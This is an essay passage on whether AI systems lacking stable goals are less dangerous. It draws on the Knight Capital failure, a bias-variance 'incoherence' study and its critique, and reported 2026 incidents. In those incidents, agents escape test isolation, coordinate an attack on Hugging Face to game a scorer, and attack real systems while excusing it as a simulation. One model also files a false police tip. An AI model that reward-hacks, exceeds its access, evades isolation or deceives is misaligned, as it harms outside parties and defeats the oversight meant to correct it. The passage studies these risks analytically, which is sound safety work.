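A stronger reply is that language models don't search through all effective plans. A model trained only to continue human writing proposes roughly what people would propose, so it resembles a quantilizer's base distribution. If developers generate 100 such plans and use the one with the highest score, no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as before, so the expected harm grows at most a hundredfold. Further training on results weakens this protection, because the model can then often produce plans that no person would have written. Veedrac's argument therefore applies more strongly to systems trained heavily on whether their plans succeed than to systems that imitate people. Human review helps in both cases if the reviewer can follow the plan, but a reviewer can easily miss a harmful step in a program of several thousand lines.

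## Are systems without a stable goal less dangerous?

A system without a stable goal has no lasting reason to resist people who try to stop it. This limits the harm it can do, but it can still do serious harm. A program that has no goal can nearly ruin a company in under an hour. In 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems while pursuing goals that probably lasted no longer than their task.

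### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, old code cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, investigated the failure. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the router had once used a function that kept sending small orders until a running count showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using this function in 2003 but left it in the program. In 2005 it moved the count elsewhere and never tested whether the old function still worked. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace the function and reused the old on-off setting to activate it. A technician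 copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked.

When the market opened, the eighth server ran the old function, which no longer had a count to make it stop. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

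Another part of Knight's system had registered that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router, much as the blue-minimising robot's firing routine took no input from its intelligent side module. Before the market opened, the system also sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the old function. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit that no automatic control enforced. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under a rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013).

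The loss depended on what the router could reach, how fast it worked and how long people took to stop it. The router did nothing to prolong those 45 minutes. A saboteur might have made the same trades, but would also have tried to hide them from Knight's staff.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Language models can also fail without pursuing anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of their error is of this kind. They gave a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into a consistent part and an inconsistent part:

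error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error.

Bias is the gap between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. Incoherence in this sense is different from violating the axioms of expected utility. A model that gave the same wrong answer every time would have an incoherence of 0, even if its preferences were circular.

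Suppose a model writes a program many times, and 60 per cent of the attempts pass a certain test. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.6, which is 0.4 short of perfect. The squared bias is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the total error is their sum, 0.40. The incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6.

With several tests, the variances and errors are each summed across the tests. Two models could each fail half the time on a set of ten tests. The first has a systematic fault: it always passes the same five tests and always fails the others, so its incoherence is 0. The second can pass any of the tests but passes each one in only half of its attempts, so its incoherence is 0.5.

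The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula based on the probabilities the model assigned to the answers.

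On every task, errors were more incoherent where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When Hägele and colleagues split repeated attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half, the longer half was also clearly more incoherent, although about equally accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, but this effect was much smaller.

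Model size had mixed effects on consistency. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on all kinds of questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they stayed as inconsistent as before or became slightly more so, though this trend was very noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a bowl-shaped function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

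Averaging several attempts reduces incoherence because it divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged. In the 60 per cent pass rate example, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 0.24 to 0.06 and the incoherence from 0.6 to about 0.27. But an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file cannot average that action with other attempts.

Hägele and colleagues infer from these results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. They imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They reason that a language model acts as an optimiser only if developers train it to, and that small errors build up over a long series of steps unless something corrects them.

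They make an exception for goals that developers train into a system by mistake. All their tasks had clear right answers, so the experiments could not show how often a badly chosen reward leads a system to consistently pursue the wrong goal. They recommend giving relatively more attention to this problem and to reward hacking, where a system gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend.

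### Is this the incoherence that matters?

*Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that this measure has little to do with danger. Incoherence is the share of the error due to variance, so it doesn't depend on how large the error is. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would hardly ever fail, but its incoherence would be almost 1. A broken model that always gave the same answer would be perfectly coherent.

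The arithmetic supports this objection. For a single result that counts as either a success or a failure, incoherence always equals the success rate, as with the 60 per cent in the example above. So an agent that did its job properly in nine runs out of ten and robbed its user in the tenth would have an incoherence of 0.9, even if the robbery followed a careful plan from beginning to end.

A reply from the paper's side conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers, and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The reply also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems, and that the study had not covered how few errors a model makes or whether the errors within one run all point the same way. Consistency within a run matters most for the risk of a wrong goal, because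 a single run can be long enough to do great harm.

The critic also disputes the emphasis on size, because larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. For Google's Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell as size increased on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. The paper's revised summary now calls the relationship inconsistent, which is fair. The paper's remark that almost none of the possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed objective is also disputed. Almost none of them produce grammatical English either, but training finds the ones that do, and AI companies now put great effort into training models to complete long tasks.

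The finding about long reasoning is stronger, but models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could cause both the length and the scatter in their answers. Comparing attempts at the same question removes much of this effect, but perhaps not all of it. Suppose a short argument can make only one answer to a question look plausible, but a long one can do so for any of three. Long attempts would then scatter more because of the question, whichever model was answering.

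The measure also groups together failures with very different causes. For example, an agent clearing out old files might delete a folder that a hospital still needs. It may have lost track of instructions that named the folder hours earlier, failed to check whether anyone was using the folder, or known that it was needed and deleted it anyway to finish the job. A reminder just before the deletion would prevent the mistake if the agent had lost track, and a prompt to check would help if it hadn't looked, but neither would help if it already knew. If the agent deleted the folder in some runs and not in others, the measure would count all these cases as variance.

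The models in the study were among the best available in the summer of 2025, but newer models have overtaken them. In four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude models worked on a single exercise for 10 to 34 hours. These runs don't establish whether errors have become more systematic, but a model that can work on one task for 34 hours has plenty of time to pursue a bad plan.

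A better reason to expect less harm from inconsistent systems is that errors in different directions partly cancel. Suppose 1,000 agents each order stock for a chain of shops, and each order is off by ten units. If each agent is equally likely to order too much or too little, independently of the others, the chain's total will typically be off by about 10 × √1,000 ≈ 316 units. If they all order too much, the total will be off by 10,000 units.

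This protection has two limits. First, destructive errors don't cancel out. If each of the 1,000 agents has a 1 per cent chance of deleting a database, the company can expect to lose ten databases, whether or not the errors have a common cause. Second, the errors stay independent only as long as the agents do.

### Seven hundred agents with a common aim

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and broke into its servers. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, an independent AI evaluation group, wrote after six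 days of work at OpenAI.

The agents were not distracted in the way the French poetry example describes. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs were unintentionally impossible to attack in the permitted way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to get a passing score. They soon worked out the answers but expected the automated scorer to reject answers not obtained in the permitted way. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

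As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer. The agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. So they attacked another company because of a false belief about their own test, and learned little about the scorer from the attack.

Most of this evidence suggests that the agents' goals lasted for a single task. They were trying to get a passing score, and when they discussed falsifying the records of their actions, their stated aim was always to fool the scorer, not people. This is reward hacking on a large scale, so the incident supports Hägele and colleagues' advice about what to focus on much more strongly than their comparison of AI failures to industrial accidents.

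However, some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing so that others could learn from them. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do this unless it had already given up. Some probably had, since the agents recruiting volunteers looked for those with little of their working budget left. But METR also found a general inclination to help other agents. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so the agents may have learned a habit of collaborating and applied it where it did harm. METR did not investigate this.

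The shared aim also outlasted individual runs, because messages stayed on the board after the agents that wrote them had stopped, and new agents could read them and continue the work. One agent took over from an earlier one and handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total while it was active. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. None of them needed a goal that extended beyond its own task, because they could pick up the shared aim from the messages.

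METR's conclusions are limited because the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes and may have presented the attackers' motives too charitably. The investigation also covered events only up to 13 July, and did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether the attackers would have done something worse in other circumstances. The attackers could therefore have had a longer-lasting goal, though nothing METR reported requires one.

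### Claude on other people's computers

In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them. Anthropic found no evidence that they pursued goals beyond the assigned exercise, coordinated with each other, or tried to hide their actions. It blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, the latter meaning a tendency to explain away signs that the systems were real.

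In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. The researchers reran the model from points midway through the incident, with changes that made a simulation less plausible. The model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence against a simulation was unambiguous. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation may therefore have been more of an excuse for the attack than the reason for it.

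An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real. But when the researchers reran the model, it kept attacking in most runs. This inconsistency is not reassuring, because it means the good outcome was partly luck.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. If a harmful action counts as a failure, the formula from *The Hot Mess of AI* gives

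Mythos 5: error 0.80 = 0.64 + 0.16, so incoherence is 0.2

Newer models: error 0.30 = 0.09 + 0.21, so incoherence is 0.7.

The newer models score as more incoherent on this measure because they do harm less often. It is uncertain how far these rates apply outside a simulation, but the example shows that a model's incoherence score cannot establish whether it is safe.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes much less severe cases. In tests and internal use, Claude submitted forms on real websites when it should not have, exploited a basic software flaw, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, but it cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations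 (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This is goal-directed behaviour within a task, which we would expect from Soares's argument about obstacles.

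One case looks more like a misapplied routine. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it filled in the police tip form and claimed to have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports.

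The model had nothing to gain from misleading the police. A habit of filling empty boxes with plausible text is enough to explain what it did. It may also have had the modest goal of completing an example task. Researchers could test this by blocking the form and seeing whether the model looked for another way to send the tip. The website marked the message as spam and never forwarded it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

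### How far the harm can spread

A routine can do harm only through the access it already has, and usually only until somebody notices. A false tip in a spam folder did almost no harm, while Knight's router, with direct access to the stock market, lost about $10 million for every minute it ran. Simple controls work well against such failures because a routine doesn't search for ways around them. If Knight had enforced the $2 million limit automatically, the router would not have tried to open another account. But controls that depend on people noticing a problem come too late if the harm is instant or irreversible, as it could be in a power plant.

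A goal that lasts for only one task is more dangerous because the system may gain access that nobody gave it. OpenAI's agents began in isolation and ended up inside another company's servers, so developers can't work out the worst case just from the tools they provided. Some of these systems do respond to clearer information. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of its exercise, but it went ahead much less often when researchers reran the exercise with signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

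A lasting goal would also give a system reasons to hide, to keep itself running and to keep pursuing that goal in its next task, the behaviour that the power-seeking theorems describe. None of these incidents provides good evidence of such a goal. If they are typical, people should expect harm from current systems to be serious but possible to interrupt, and developers could prevent much of it by isolating their tests properly and giving models a way to report that a task is impossible.

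That reassurance depends on tasks ending. The agents in these incidents had exercises to finish, and their runs stopped within hours or days. If a company tells an agent to keep a business profitable, the task has no natural end. The agent then has the same reasons as a system with a lasting goal to protect its position, even if it would drop the task as soon as its owner withdrew it.
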